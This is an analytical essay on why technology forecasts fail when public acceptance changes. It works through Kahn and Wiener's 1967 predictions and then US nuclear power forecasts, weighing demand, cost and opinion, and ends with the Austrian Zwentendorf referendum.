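# Technology Forecasts That Failed When Public Values Changed, and What They Imply for AI

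## What a technology forecast assumes about the public

Technology forecasters predict which machines, materials and techniques people will invent, how well these will work and how widely they will spread. Governments and companies use these predictions to decide what to fund, build and regulate. Forecasting became a discipline in the United States after the Second World War, when the armed forces wanted to know which new technologies would matter to them. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates its modern beginnings to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report to the Army Air Forces by a committee under Theodore von Karman. The RAND Corporation, created in the late 1940s to do research for the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers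 after reading a summary of the others' responses. Private companies took up forecasting in earnest during the 1960s and 1970s.

Some technology forecasts fail because the technology never works, but others fail even though it works roughly as promised. Nuclear power is the most cited example of the second kind. People often attribute these failures to the public no longer accepting the technology, or coming to care more about other things. That explanation is easy to offer afterwards but hard to test, partly because "forecast" can mean several kinds of prediction and "values" several kinds of opinion.

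### Kinds of forecast, kinds of opinion

The National Research Council's committee defined technology forecasting as predicting the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. Unlike performance, which an engineer can measure in a laboratory, diffusion depends on other people's decisions.

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do and when, for example that supermarket self-service checkouts will recognise loose fruit without a barcode by 2030. An adoption forecast predicts how much of the technology people will build, buy or use, for example that half of all supermarkets will have such a checkout by 2032. An impact forecast predicts its effects on the economy, politics or daily life, for example that supermarkets will employ a third fewer cashiers. If customers prefer to queue for a cashier, the capability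 forecast could be right and the other two wrong.

The opinions of a shopper in the same shop include values, attitudes and priorities. A value is a lasting, general standard by which people judge things, such as safety, privacy or fairness. If she thinks that nobody should film her without asking, she holds privacy as a value, and she probably held it ten years ago. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as the cameras above the new checkouts. Learning that the cameras store nothing could change her attitude in an afternoon without changing her view of privacy. A priority is the weight a value or goal gets when it competes with others for money or attention. When food prices jump, she may switch to a cheaper shop that has the cameras, because this year the bill matters more to her than privacy.

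Public acceptance is the willingness of citizens, buyers, neighbours and lawmakers to let a technology be used. It can collapse when people's attitudes toward the technology worsen or their priorities change, even if their values stay the same. Values also change, usually slowly. One way is cohort replacement, in which a population's average view shifts as older generations die and younger ones reach adulthood, even if no individual changes their mind.

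### Where acceptance enters the arithmetic

A simple product shows what an adoption forecast needs to get right:

deployment = potential market × affordable share × accepted and permitted share

The potential market is the number of units people would take if price and objections didn't matter. The affordable share is the fraction of that market for which the technology is cheap enough. The last term is the fraction of those affordable units that buyers will use, neighbours will tolerate and the law allows.

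Suppose the market doubles from 100 units to 200, half of it can afford the technology throughout, and acceptance falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

| | Potential market | Affordable share | Accepted and permitted share | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the forecaster writes | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Forecast, with acceptance held at 0.9 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Outcome | 200 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 30 |

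Deployment falls by a third even though the market doubles. The forecaster predicted the market and the price correctly, but forecast three times the actual level of deployment. The affordable share of 0.5 doesn't affect this result, because any constant share cancels out and leaves 2 × ⅓ = ⅔. Deployment would have grown only if acceptance had stayed above 0.45.

Many forecasters leave out the last term, acceptance. Some extend a curve fitted to past sales, which already reflects the level of acceptance at the time of those sales. Others multiply the market by the affordable share alone, which sets acceptance at 1. Either way, the forecaster assumes that acceptance will stay constant, usually without saying so. The National Research Council warns that extrapolation treats the future as a logical extension of the past and becomes unreliable when the forces behind the trend change. Much recent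 quantitative work concentrates on performance curves, which track how a technology's cost or performance improves over time or with accumulated production. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* summarises a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. These curves help forecast capability and the affordable share, but they have no term for acceptance.

Forecasters have been advised to consider public values since at least 1983, when Joseph Martino, who wrote an early definition of technology forecasting, proposed that they consider political, social, cultural and religious dimensions alongside technical and economic ones. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of American energy forecasts for the year 2000, explains why this is hard to do with a model. A model can earn high confidence only if, among other conditions, the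 system it describes keeps the same structure over time and does not shift when conditions outside the model do. Satellite orbits meet these conditions, but national energy use does not. Craig and colleagues therefore advise forecasters not to assume fixed laws of human behaviour.

They also describe a rare attempt to let values change. In one scenario in *Seven Tomorrows* (1982), by the futures group at SRI International, a research institute, a remarkable individual in the American West preaches a life of low environmental impact and the country reorganises itself around the message. The group included it as the deliberately implausible scenario.

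### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

A set of forecasts from 1967 allows a partial test of how much the missing term matters. That year Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they called very likely before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges assess the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each judge independently marked every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

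The panel judged about 45 of the 100 forecasts good and timely. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of them. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign of huge overconfidence, with some reservations, because many items were vague, the book is ambiguous about how far it meant to predict anything, and nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same list as a baseline. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, got a similar result when he went through the list himself. He decided that 49 per cent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close.

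Accuracy varied widely across the nine fields into which Albright divided the list. Forecasts in computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, while those in every other field were less than about 50 per cent correct. The other fields include transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, agriculture and the environment, according to the Bell Labs summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

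Albright attributes the better record of computing and communications forecasts to trends that were already visible in 1967. Capability had risen steadily and costs had fallen steadily, so a forecaster had only to extend the trends. Falling costs also reinforce themselves, because cheaper equipment lets more people experiment and contribute improvements. Albright does not attribute the gap to public acceptance, though that may seem a natural explanation, since an airport or a power station needs the consent of neighbours and regulators and a faster chip does not.

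Military forecasts help to separate the two explanations. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), a later accuracy assessment, found much the same pattern, with categories heavy in sensing, processing and distributing information tending to do better than those concerned with physical effects. An army does not depend on consumer demand and, unlike an airport, seldom has to win over its neighbours. If the gap between information technology and everything else appears in military forecasts too, consumer acceptance is unlikely to be its main cause. The comparison is rough, since accuracy scores vary widely between such reviews (one that the paper cites reported only 0.14), and the cost explanation remains a hypothesis in both studies.

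The failed forecasts also suggest that public acceptance was not the main problem. Of the four forecasts that Albright's judges rated lowest, two concerned human hibernation and one concerned cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence. Those technologies could not be built, or not at the promised price. Public acceptance is a more plausible explanation for the failure of the fourth, which concerned the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The United States blasted a large crater in the Nevada desert in 1962 to test the idea, so the explosives could move earth, but fallout, public objections and cost stood in the way.

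In the late 1990s, the economist John Kay looked back at Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* and suggested another that failed because the public didn't want it. Automated grocery stores, he wrote, "are technically feasible, but we don't want them." He gave no evidence that people didn't want them, and supermarkets have since installed many self-service checkouts. Shoppers' attitudes may have changed, or the machines may simply have been too expensive before. Kay's list of failed forecasts also includes giant supersonic jets and a large expansion of nuclear power, for which the engineering was much further along than it was for hibernation.

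Cost and acceptance are separate terms in the product, so both can affect deployment in the same case. If falling prices raise the affordable share from 0.2 to 0.8 while acceptance drops from 0.9 to 0.3, deployment in a market of constant size still rises by a third. Computing costs fell so far, for so long, that a forecaster could ignore public acceptance and be roughly right. Where costs stay flat, an error about acceptance produces a proportional error in the forecast. A legal ban is the extreme case because it sets acceptance to zero, which no price cut can offset.

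Steady cost trends therefore better explain why the computing forecasts did well. Lack of public acceptance may explain some of the misses in other fields, but we can't tell how many from the scoring, because the judges marked whether an innovation had arrived and did not have to say why it hadn't. The list also mixes forecasts about adoption, such as "pervasive business use of computers," with forecasts about capability, such as human hibernation.

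### Assumption drag

A forecaster may start with a reasonable assumption about the public and then keep it too long. William Ascher (1978) calls this error "assumption drag" in *Forecasting*, a study of fifty years of expert predictions about population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. The term refers to continued reliance on core assumptions after evidence has shown them to be outdated.

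*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) describes an example from Denmark. The oil crises of 1973 and 1979 raised petrol prices while real wages fell, and Danish road traffic declined for the first time in decades. Forecasters recalibrated their models to assume the decline would last, and they kept using those assumptions when traffic boomed again during the 1980s. The average error of Danish road forecasts grew from 3 per cent to 55 per cent in about a decade, because the forecasts underestimated traffic.

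Prices and wages explain the drivers' behaviour well enough without any change in values. The case is still useful because the Danish forecasters had updated their assumption. They mistook a short slump for a permanent one, then held on to the new assumption as stubbornly as others hold on to old ones. Anyone who reads two bad years of polling as a lasting turn against a technology could make the same mistake.

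Drag also differs from surprise. According to Craig and colleagues, Ascher doubted that long-term forecasts would become more accurate, because society changes quickly and in ways nobody anticipates. If there was no evidence of a change yet when the forecaster wrote, the fair criticism is that the range of outcomes was too narrow. If polls, lawsuits or cancelled orders had already shown the change, the forecaster should have dropped the assumption. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what evidence existed on the date of the forecast.

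Forecasters' own values make drag worse. Craig and colleagues report a survey in which close to 200 American energy experts graded energy studies from the 1970s. One group favoured growth and nuclear power, and the other gave more weight to the environment. The physicist Amory Lovins had sketched a future of low energy use. The growth-minded group gave the analytical quality of his work an E, and the environmental group gave it an A minus. His figure for total American energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, but he expected renewable sources to supply 26 per cent of it and they supplied 7. The experts who gave him an E were too sure that demand would keep growing, but his accurate total is not good evidence that he understood what the public would accept.

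### Four checks

Someone who blames a missed forecast on changed public values should be able to answer four questions about the case:

1. Capability: did the technology work?
2. Timing: did opinion turn before deployment fell?
3. Comparison: did places with the same technology but different opinion diverge?
4. Rival causes: could cost, demand or new information explain the miss alone?

The capability check is whether the technology did what its promoters promised, at roughly the promised scale. Human hibernation fails this check, so public attitudes aren't needed to explain why the forecast failed. Partial failures are harder to classify, because people may stop buying a machine that works but often breaks down, and this can look like a change in their values.

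A technology's decline should be dated from when people stopped ordering or approving new units, because large projects take years to finish and completions can keep rising long after orders collapse. If orders fell before opinion turned hostile, opinion cannot have started the decline, although it may have deepened it. Polls also need care because they record stated preference (what people say they want), while purchases and votes show revealed preference (what people do). People may tell a pollster that they distrust a product they use every day.

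The comparison check comes closest to an experiment. If two countries could buy the same equipment at similar prices, and deployment stalled only in the one where the public had turned against it, the loss of acceptance is a strong candidate for the cause. If deployment stalled in both, the cause is more likely something they shared, such as a recession or a rise in interest rates. Countries are never perfectly matched. One may have cheap gas, or courts that give objectors more chances to delay a project. Such courts can let a determined minority reduce the permitted share even when average opinion doesn't change.

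Rival causes take the most work to sort out, because the product's terms affect one another. When objectors win a two-year delay, they raise the cost of the project, and an accountant will later record the result as a cost problem. People also make the opposite mistake and give a cultural explanation for an effect of prices. American energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range that forecasters in the 1970s had thought possible. Craig and colleagues attribute this mainly to the economy's ability to become more efficient after the oil embargoes. A price shock can bring that about even if people's values stay the same, so the low energy use does not by itself show that the nation had learned to value conservation.

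New information can have a similar effect. Buyers who learn that a product is more dangerous than its maker had told them may change their attitude toward it and abandon it, even if they value safety no more than before. To show that their values had changed, one would look for signs that they had become stricter about safety in general, including for products unrelated to the bad news.

Some forecasts were too high from the start. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* found that planners overestimated rail passenger numbers in nine cases out of ten, by more than 100 per cent on average. The second most common reason that project managers and researchers gave for the rail errors was that promoters had deliberately exaggerated traffic to get their lines approved. These exaggerated forecasts would have been wrong even if passengers' opinions of trains had stayed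 the same.

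## Nuclear power in the United States

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated civilian reactors, forecast that the United States would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, the output of roughly a thousand large reactors. The actual figure was about 98 gigawatts, so the forecast was eight to fifteen times too high. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the government's Energy Information Administration, treat it as one of the exaggerated projections made about many new technologies. That may be fair, but it doesn't explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors.

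### Whose forecast it was

Marvel and May's *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* attributes a similar figure, 1,200 gigawatts by 2000, to the Energy Information Administration (EIA). The figure is older than the EIA, which Congress created in 1977, and it came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975, listed it in a survey of published forecasts from about that time, as one of four cases from the AEC's *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000* (1974). The confusion probably arose because the AEC's reactor programmes passed to another new agency in 1975 and later to the Department of Energy, which houses the EIA.

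The four cases make it possible to see what the AEC let vary:

| Case | What the AEC assumed | Gigawatts in 1985 | Gigawatts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Late equipment, strikes, low labour productivity and regulatory problems keep causing delays | 231 | 850 |
| B | Building and licensing improve a little, and a plant takes 8 years | 260 | 1,200 |
| C | New laws let building start before the safety review ends, and a plant takes about 6 years | 275 | 1,400 |
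| D | People cut non-essential uses of electricity | 250 | 1,090 |

The AEC's cases differ in how fast the industry could build reactors and how much electricity people would want. None includes the possibility that the public would refuse reactors, so the AEC was assuming that public acceptance would not change.

The Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project, which the NRC included in the same survey, did allow for environmental objections. Its scenarios for nuclear capacity in 2000 ranged from 818 gigawatts down to 49, and in the lowest ones the country avoided new reactors to protect the environment. Actual capacity fell within the 49 to 180 gigawatts that the project gave for a country that used energy much more efficiently. These scenarios were choices for the country to consider, not predictions, and they assumed slow growth in energy use as well as environmental objections, so their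 accuracy doesn't show which mattered more.

Forecasts of nuclear capacity in 1980 rose and fell with reactor orders. According to a table from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), forecasters in 1962 expected 40 gigawatts. As orders came in, they raised the figure to 95 in 1966, 145 in 1967 and 151 in 1971, then lowered it to 132 in 1972 and a provisional 102 in 1974. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 51.8 gigawatts in operation in January 1979 (GAO 1979), closest to the 1962 forecast, which was made before the boom in orders.

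Forecasts for 2000 were shrinking too. The GAO's own figure, which reflected government expectations before the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, was 340 gigawatts. Forecasts had already fallen by nearly three-quarters from the AEC's 1,200 gigawatts before the accident that people usually blame for the industry's decline.

### Orders and cancellations

The boom in reactor orders began in December 1963, when General Electric sold a New Jersey utility a 650-megawatt reactor at Oyster Creek for a fixed price of $66 million, accepting a possible loss in order to open the market. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, a history of the industry, counts about 50 reactors ordered during 1966 and 1967, and another 126 between 1970 and 1974 after subtracting cancellations. Utilities averaged 23 orders a year from 1965 to 1973. Even at that pace they would have ordered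 only about 640 more reactors by 2000, so orders would have had to speed up to reach the AEC's middle figures.

It ended within about two years. Oil-producing countries cut supplies in late 1973, a recession followed, and utilities began to cancel coal and nuclear plants and slow construction of others. In the three years after 1974 they cancelled 27 reactors and ordered 11. Two of the 32 large generating units they ordered in 1978 were nuclear. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago ordered both under contracts that let it withdraw for a negligible fee, and it did so ten years later.

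The House science committee asked Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to assess the industry's prospects. The resulting report, *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), described nuclear power as an option that no utility would seriously consider. According to its chapter *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, utilities had ordered 246 gigawatts in all and cancelled about 110. They had cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 orders placed since 1975, and had placed none after 1978. They had spent almost $10 billion on abandoned plants at 26 sites.

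Even if utilities had finished every reactor they ordered, the country would have had 246 gigawatts, less than a third of the bottom of the AEC's 1972 range. Cancellations account for only about a tenth of the gap between the forecast 1,200 gigawatts and the actual 98. Utilities never ordered most of the missing reactors, so neighbours never had the chance to object to them. Any explanation of the forecast's failure must therefore explain why utilities stopped wanting new plants.

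### What slower demand explains

American electricity use grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982. Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending the trend line, without considering economic growth or how customers respond to prices. From 1970 to 1982 electricity prices rose by about 4 per cent a year after inflation, reversing a 20-year decline. Utilities lowered their ten-year forecasts every year from 1974, but the forecasts stayed too high for years, an example of the assumption drag Ascher described. In 1977 utilities still overestimated the capacity they would have in 1982 by 75 gigawatts.

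Small differences in a growth rate become large over 28 years, the time from the AEC's forecast to 2000:

- at 7.1 per cent a year, demand multiplies by 1.071²⁸, or about 6.8
- at 2.6 per cent a year, it multiplies by 1.026²⁸, or about 2.05

Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.30. Demand in 2000 would therefore be 30 per cent of what the old trend implied. If nuclear power had kept the share of the system that the AEC's 1,200 gigawatts implied, slower demand alone would have reduced it to about 360 gigawatts. The real figure of 98 is 27 per cent of that:

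1,200 × 0.30 × 0.27 ≈ 98

Lower demand therefore accounts for about 840 gigawatts of the 1,100-gigawatt shortfall. Cost, public acceptance and all other factors account for the remaining 260 or so, about a quarter of the total.

This estimate is rough and depends on the order in which the causes are counted. Their effects multiply, so whichever is counted first looks larger. If cost and public acceptance were counted first, they would account for about 870 gigawatts of the shortfall, and slower demand for only 230. Percentages give a more neutral comparison. Slower demand cut the forecast by about 70 per cent, and cost and acceptance cut the remainder by about 73 per cent. By this measure, they matter about equally.

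A different adjustment attributes more of the miss to demand. Utilities already had power stations in 1972 and needed new ones mainly for growth. At the old growth rate, the system would have added 5.8 times its 1972 size by 2000, compared with only 1.05 times at the new rate. This cuts the market for new plants to 18 per cent of what the trend implied, and reduces the 1,200 gigawatts to about 220. The other causes then account for only 120 gigawatts, or about a ninth of the miss. Their share is probably between a ninth and a quarter when demand is counted first, because utilities also needed some new plants to replace old ones.

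The corrected forecast changes little under different growth assumptions. The AEC did not necessarily use 7.1 per cent, since the NRC matched Case A, the lowest, with growth of 5.5 to 6.5 per cent a year. Replacing 6 per cent with 2.6 per cent over the 26 years from 1974 lowers Case A from 850 gigawatts to about 364, close to the earlier result of 360. The 2.6 per cent rate is not exact for the whole period either. Gielecki and Hewlett found growth of 2.9 per cent a year from 1974 to 1993, which would raise the corrected forecast from 360 gigawatts to about 390.

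In 1994 the EIA expected the whole American power system, including coal, gas and dams, to reach 819 gigawatts in 2010. The low end of the AEC's forecast for 2000 was 825 gigawatts of nuclear power alone. The AEC would have been wrong even if Americans had welcomed new reactors.

Still, demand doesn't fully explain the collapse. Utilities ordered 30 large non-nuclear units in 1978, so they still wanted some new plants but had stopped choosing reactors.

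### What cost explains

After inflation, the cost of a reactor rose more than fivefold between plants that opened in 1971 and those due to open in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant rose about threefold. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* identifies this difference as the biggest incentive to cancel reactors before coal plants. Coal plants also took 40 to 50 per cent less time to build, which mattered to utilities that no longer knew how much power their customers would want.

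Gielecki and Hewlett report an EIA study that compared the first cost estimate for each of 75 reactors with its final cost. The figures below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and exclude interest.

| Construction began | Plants | First estimate | Final cost | Final cost ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
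| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities learned to raise their estimates, but actual costs still exceeded them. Even when a plant was 90 per cent complete, its owners underestimated the final cost by about 14 per cent. The reactors of 1966–67 cost twice their first estimate, so overruns were large from the start of the boom.

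The rise in costs damaged the utilities' finances. In 1970 almost 80 per cent of them had one of the two highest credit ratings, but by the early 1980s fewer than a quarter did. In 1981 the average utility's shares sold for 70 per cent of the book value of its assets, so issuing new shares to pay for a plant would have diluted the holdings of existing shareholders. Utilities' annual spending on new plants rose from $10 billion in 1970 to over $28 billion in 1982, and they had to raise more than two-thirds of it from outside investors.

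Some economists foresaw the industry's trouble without considering public opinion. Joskow and Baughman (1976), in *The Future of the U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry*, simulated the electricity industry with a model of supply, demand and the finances of regulated utilities. They concluded that two or three of the five companies selling reactors in the United States would have to leave the market or find more orders abroad.

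### The polls beside the dates

Cost and demand had already undermined the industry before most Americans doubted it. Alvin Weinberg, a leading figure in American reactor development, wrote in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question we missed rather badly in the very early days" (quoted in Rosa 2001, *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*). But around that time, the Harris poll still found three supporters of nuclear power for every opponent. *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported this figure in its review of more than forty polls after Three Mile Island.

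| Date | Reactor orders | Harris poll on nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 20 after cancellations, the last good year | |
| 1975–77 | 11 placed, 27 cancelled | About three to one in favour in the mid-1970s |
| October 1978 | 2 during the year, the last ever placed by 1984 | Two to one in favour, but 56% to 35% against a plant in one's own community |
| Just after the accident, spring 1979 | None | Lead for building more falls from 26 points to 1 |
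| August 1979 | None | Lead recovers to 19 points |
| January 1980 | None | Lead of 12 points |

Reactor orders collapsed three or four years before the Harris poll recorded a change in local opinion and more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Public opinion was still favourable when the decline began, so a national loss of acceptance can't have started it.

The best evidence for the other side is that in October 1978 Harris found, for the first time, a strong majority against a local plant. A reactor needs a site, so its neighbours' consent matters more than national opinion. When CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question just after Three Mile Island, the answers had barely changed. Americans had turned against living near a reactor before the accident, though they still favoured reactors in general. But by then utilities were proposing hardly any new sites,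 so the new local majority had few chances to block one.

The accident was frightening, though it injured nobody. A valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. About 140,000 people left the area. In polls, the lead of supporters over opponents of building more reactors nearly disappeared and then partly recovered. Two polls in October and November 1979 did find more opponents than supporters, around the time an official commission published its criticism of the industry. By January 1980, supporters' lead was about half what it had been before the accident.

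These shifts look more like changes in attitude than in values. The share of people who called reactors "not so safe" rose by only 2 points between October 1978 and April 1979. Answers varied far more with the safety assurances included in the question. Across twelve questions about building more plants, Resources found that opposition could shift by 40 points with the wording. Between 67 and 75 per cent approved of a temporary halt until safety questions were resolved, but only 21 to 26 per cent objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. People seem to have applied much the same standard throughout, but disagreed or were unsure about whether reactors met it.

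Support was also shallow. Only a quarter of respondents in one poll preferred nuclear power to coal, and about one in three said they were undecided when the question allowed it. The sociologist Rosa attributes the pattern in the longer series to pragmatism, which he calls one of the nation's basic values. People distrusted the industry after accidents and broken promises about cheap power, but wanted to keep nuclear power available in case they needed it. On his reading, the public's judgement of the industry changed while its pragmatism stayed the same.

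### Did opinion act through regulation?

The polls measure majority opinion, but a determined minority could still have made reactors more expensive by winning stricter rules and longer delays. The fourth check is meant to catch hidden effects of this kind. If this happened on a large scale, the estimates above understate how much public acceptance mattered.

The first steps of this argument are well supported. Invention & Technology reports that the AEC quadrupled its regulatory staff as concern rose and the antinuclear movement grew. In a 1971 case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to make its own assessment of environmental harm before licensing a reactor, which forced new reviews across the industry. One firm counted 145 new regulations during the 1970s. The law required the agencies to pursue safety regardless of cost, and they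 often ordered changes to plants already under construction.

Between 1967 and 1974, the time needed to build a reactor rose from 5.5 to 8.5 years, while a coal plant still took about 5. For reactors ordered in 1974, interest and inflation made up nearly half of the average total cost of $730 million. Protests could therefore raise the cost of a reactor by delaying it, even without a change in national opinion.

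Regulators also had safety concerns of their own. Reactor size had grown much faster than operating experience. The largest commercial plant in service in the mid-1960s produced about 200 megawatts, while utilities were ordering units of 500 to 800 megawatts and, before the end of 1967, of nearly 1,100. A large core stays hot after shutdown and can melt without emergency cooling. Engineers had not fully tested the emergency systems, and calculations in 1971 suggested that steam pressure might keep the water away from the hottest parts of the core. As late as 1969, the AEC had only three people checking these systems.

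The tests that finally settled the matter in 1978 came out better than the calculations. But nobody could have known that in 1971, and a regulator would have had to act even if no one had protested. Gielecki and Hewlett accordingly give two causes for stricter regulation, public pressure and the need to solve engineering problems in a technology that was still maturing. They don't divide the cost between them. They also attribute part of the increase to things other than rules:

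- the jump to large plants before utilities had learned from small ones
- savings from size that never arrived, because larger plants took far longer to build
- custom designs, which limited what one project could teach the next

Some of the delay had nothing to do with public opinion or safety. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, the AEC blamed late deliveries of heavy equipment, strikes and low productivity, and noticed many of the same problems at large coal plants. Some utilities also slowed construction to postpone spending when demand weakened. This increased their interest costs, and in the totals the delay looks like a regulatory problem.

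Comparing reactors with coal plants gives a rough upper limit on how much regulation and protest added to the cost of reactors. If coal plants became about three times as expensive and reactors about five times, reactors became about 70 per cent more expensive relative to coal plants (5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7). Public concern would account for all of that increase only if nuclear safety rules caused all of it and public pressure caused all of the rules. The true effect must be smaller, since some of the increase came from engineering and management. Coal is an imperfect comparison, though, since its costs also rose partly because Americans wanted cleaner air. From 1977 the law required new coal plants to have expensive equipment that removes sulphur.

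Public concern for the environment also helped reactors. The utility that ran the first commercial plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, chose nuclear power partly because nearby Pittsburgh had restricted smoke. The same concern later raised the cost of coal, reactors' main competitor.

The experience of individual companies also suggests that regulation alone did not make reactors unaffordable. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that several utilities had recently met their construction budgets and schedules under the same federal procedures as the rest of the industry. It concluded that the difficulties were not inherent in the technology, and that some utilities and contractors had underestimated how hard reactors were to manage.

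Public opinion affected the cost of nuclear power more strongly after Three Mile Island. The NRC issued many new directives, and by 1980 the projected building time had reached 12 years. The average number of employees at a large plant rose from 150 in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. The new rules were a response to public anger, but they also corrected faults that the accident had revealed. The official investigation, led by John Kemeny, found that the NRC had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience over safety, and that poor control-room design had contributed to the accident.

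Public concern therefore raised the price of reactors somewhat through regulation, perhaps considerably after 1979. But regulation can't account for most of the missing 1,100 gigawatts, because easing the safety rules would not have created the demand that the AEC had expected. Even coal plants that were cheaper than reactors had to find customers for their power.

### The four checks

Nuclear power passes the capability check as a working technology but fails it on price. In 1993 the country had 109 reactors, which supplied 21 per cent of its electricity. For many years, however, they worked less well than promised. The average plant ran at more than 60 per cent of its full output in only two of the years from 1973 to 1987, partly because of corrosion and other damage that engineers had not expected. By 1992 the figure was nearly 71 per cent. The failure on price was clearer. The head of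 the AEC had spoken in 1954 of electricity "too cheap to meter," but by 1992 reactors cost about as much to run as fossil-fuel plants.

The timing is evidence against the view that changed public opinion caused the collapse, but it fits better with the view that opinion prevented a recovery. By 1994 at least seven states had laws that tied new reactors to progress on disposing of nuclear waste, and Gielecki and Hewlett noted that few people seemed willing to accept a new plant nearby. Voters in a 1989 California referendum went further and closed the Rancho Seco plant, partly because it ran so poorly. But demand was still slow and costs were still high in 1994, so we can't know what utilities would have done if local opposition had been the only obstacle.

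Causes other than a change in values could explain most of the forecasting error. In May 1979, the GAO forecast that the country would have 152 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the early 1990s if the government issued no more construction permits but utilities finished every reactor that already had one. The country had 99 gigawatts in 1994. Utilities abandoned so many permitted plants that they limited nuclear power more than a halt to new permits alone would have. Some of those cancellations followed the stricter rules after the accident, so public acceptance may have contributed, but the larger pressures were surplus capacity and the cost of finishing the plants.

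The American record can't show whether costs or public acceptance explains the cancellation of nuclear plants. Coal and nuclear plants faced the same slump in demand, and utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units, but either explanation fits that difference. Lang (2017), in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s*, argues that reactor costs in seven countries fell until about 1967 and then rose. He blames a disruption to the industry's progress, without which he thinks nuclear power could now cost about a tenth as much. The early fall may partly reflect manufacturers selling reactors at a loss, and projecting from it is speculative. But if costs began rising in so many countries at about the same time, American opinion is unlikely to have been the only cause. A fairer test would compare countries that faced similar oil shocks and could buy similar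 reactors but whose publics or governments chose differently, such as France, which kept building.

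## Nuclear power outside the United States, and the return of support

Austria shows the effect of public opinion more clearly than France does, because Austrians voted on a reactor that was already finished. In most countries people argued about plants that utilities had not yet paid for, so it is hard to separate the effect of opinion from that of cost.

### Austria's finished reactor

The reactor, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, had a capacity of about 732 megawatts and took four years to build. Protests grew from 1974. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, backed the plant, as did the trade unions, industry and the chamber of commerce. Kreisky tried to win over individual deputies from the opposition People's Party and, when that failed, called a referendum. He expected to win, according to *Before the referendum*, a history on the plant's website.

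The People's Party had dropped its support for the plant in 1977. Its members campaigned harder after Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by hdgö, Austria's museum of contemporary history. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted no, on a turnout of 64 per cent. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so the plant would have opened if about 15,000 no voters had voted yes. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and in 1985 the owners agreed to sell off the fuel and parts. The total cost was 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion, according to Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*.

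The plant never ran because voters rejected it, and most other explanations do not fit. Germany ran reactors of the same series for decades, so the design worked. The owners had already spent the construction money, so a no vote saved them little besides fuel and wages.

It is harder to say whether Austrians' values had changed. Some people probably voted no to oppose Kreisky, although his party won its largest ever share of the vote six months later. The 1984 protests against a hydroelectric dam at Hainburg are better evidence of a change in values. A dam poses no radiation risk, so at least some Austrians had come to give nature more weight in general. A Green party entered parliament in 1986, though with only about 5 per cent of the vote.

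*The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (1980), a paper from the polling company GfK, reports that the result surprised Austrian politicians. Referendums are hard to forecast because a tiny difference in opinion can decide whether nuclear power is allowed at all. The best forecast in 1978 would have been even odds that the plant would be allowed to operate. Averaging the two outcomes would have predicted half a plant, which was impossible.

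### Germany closes working reactors

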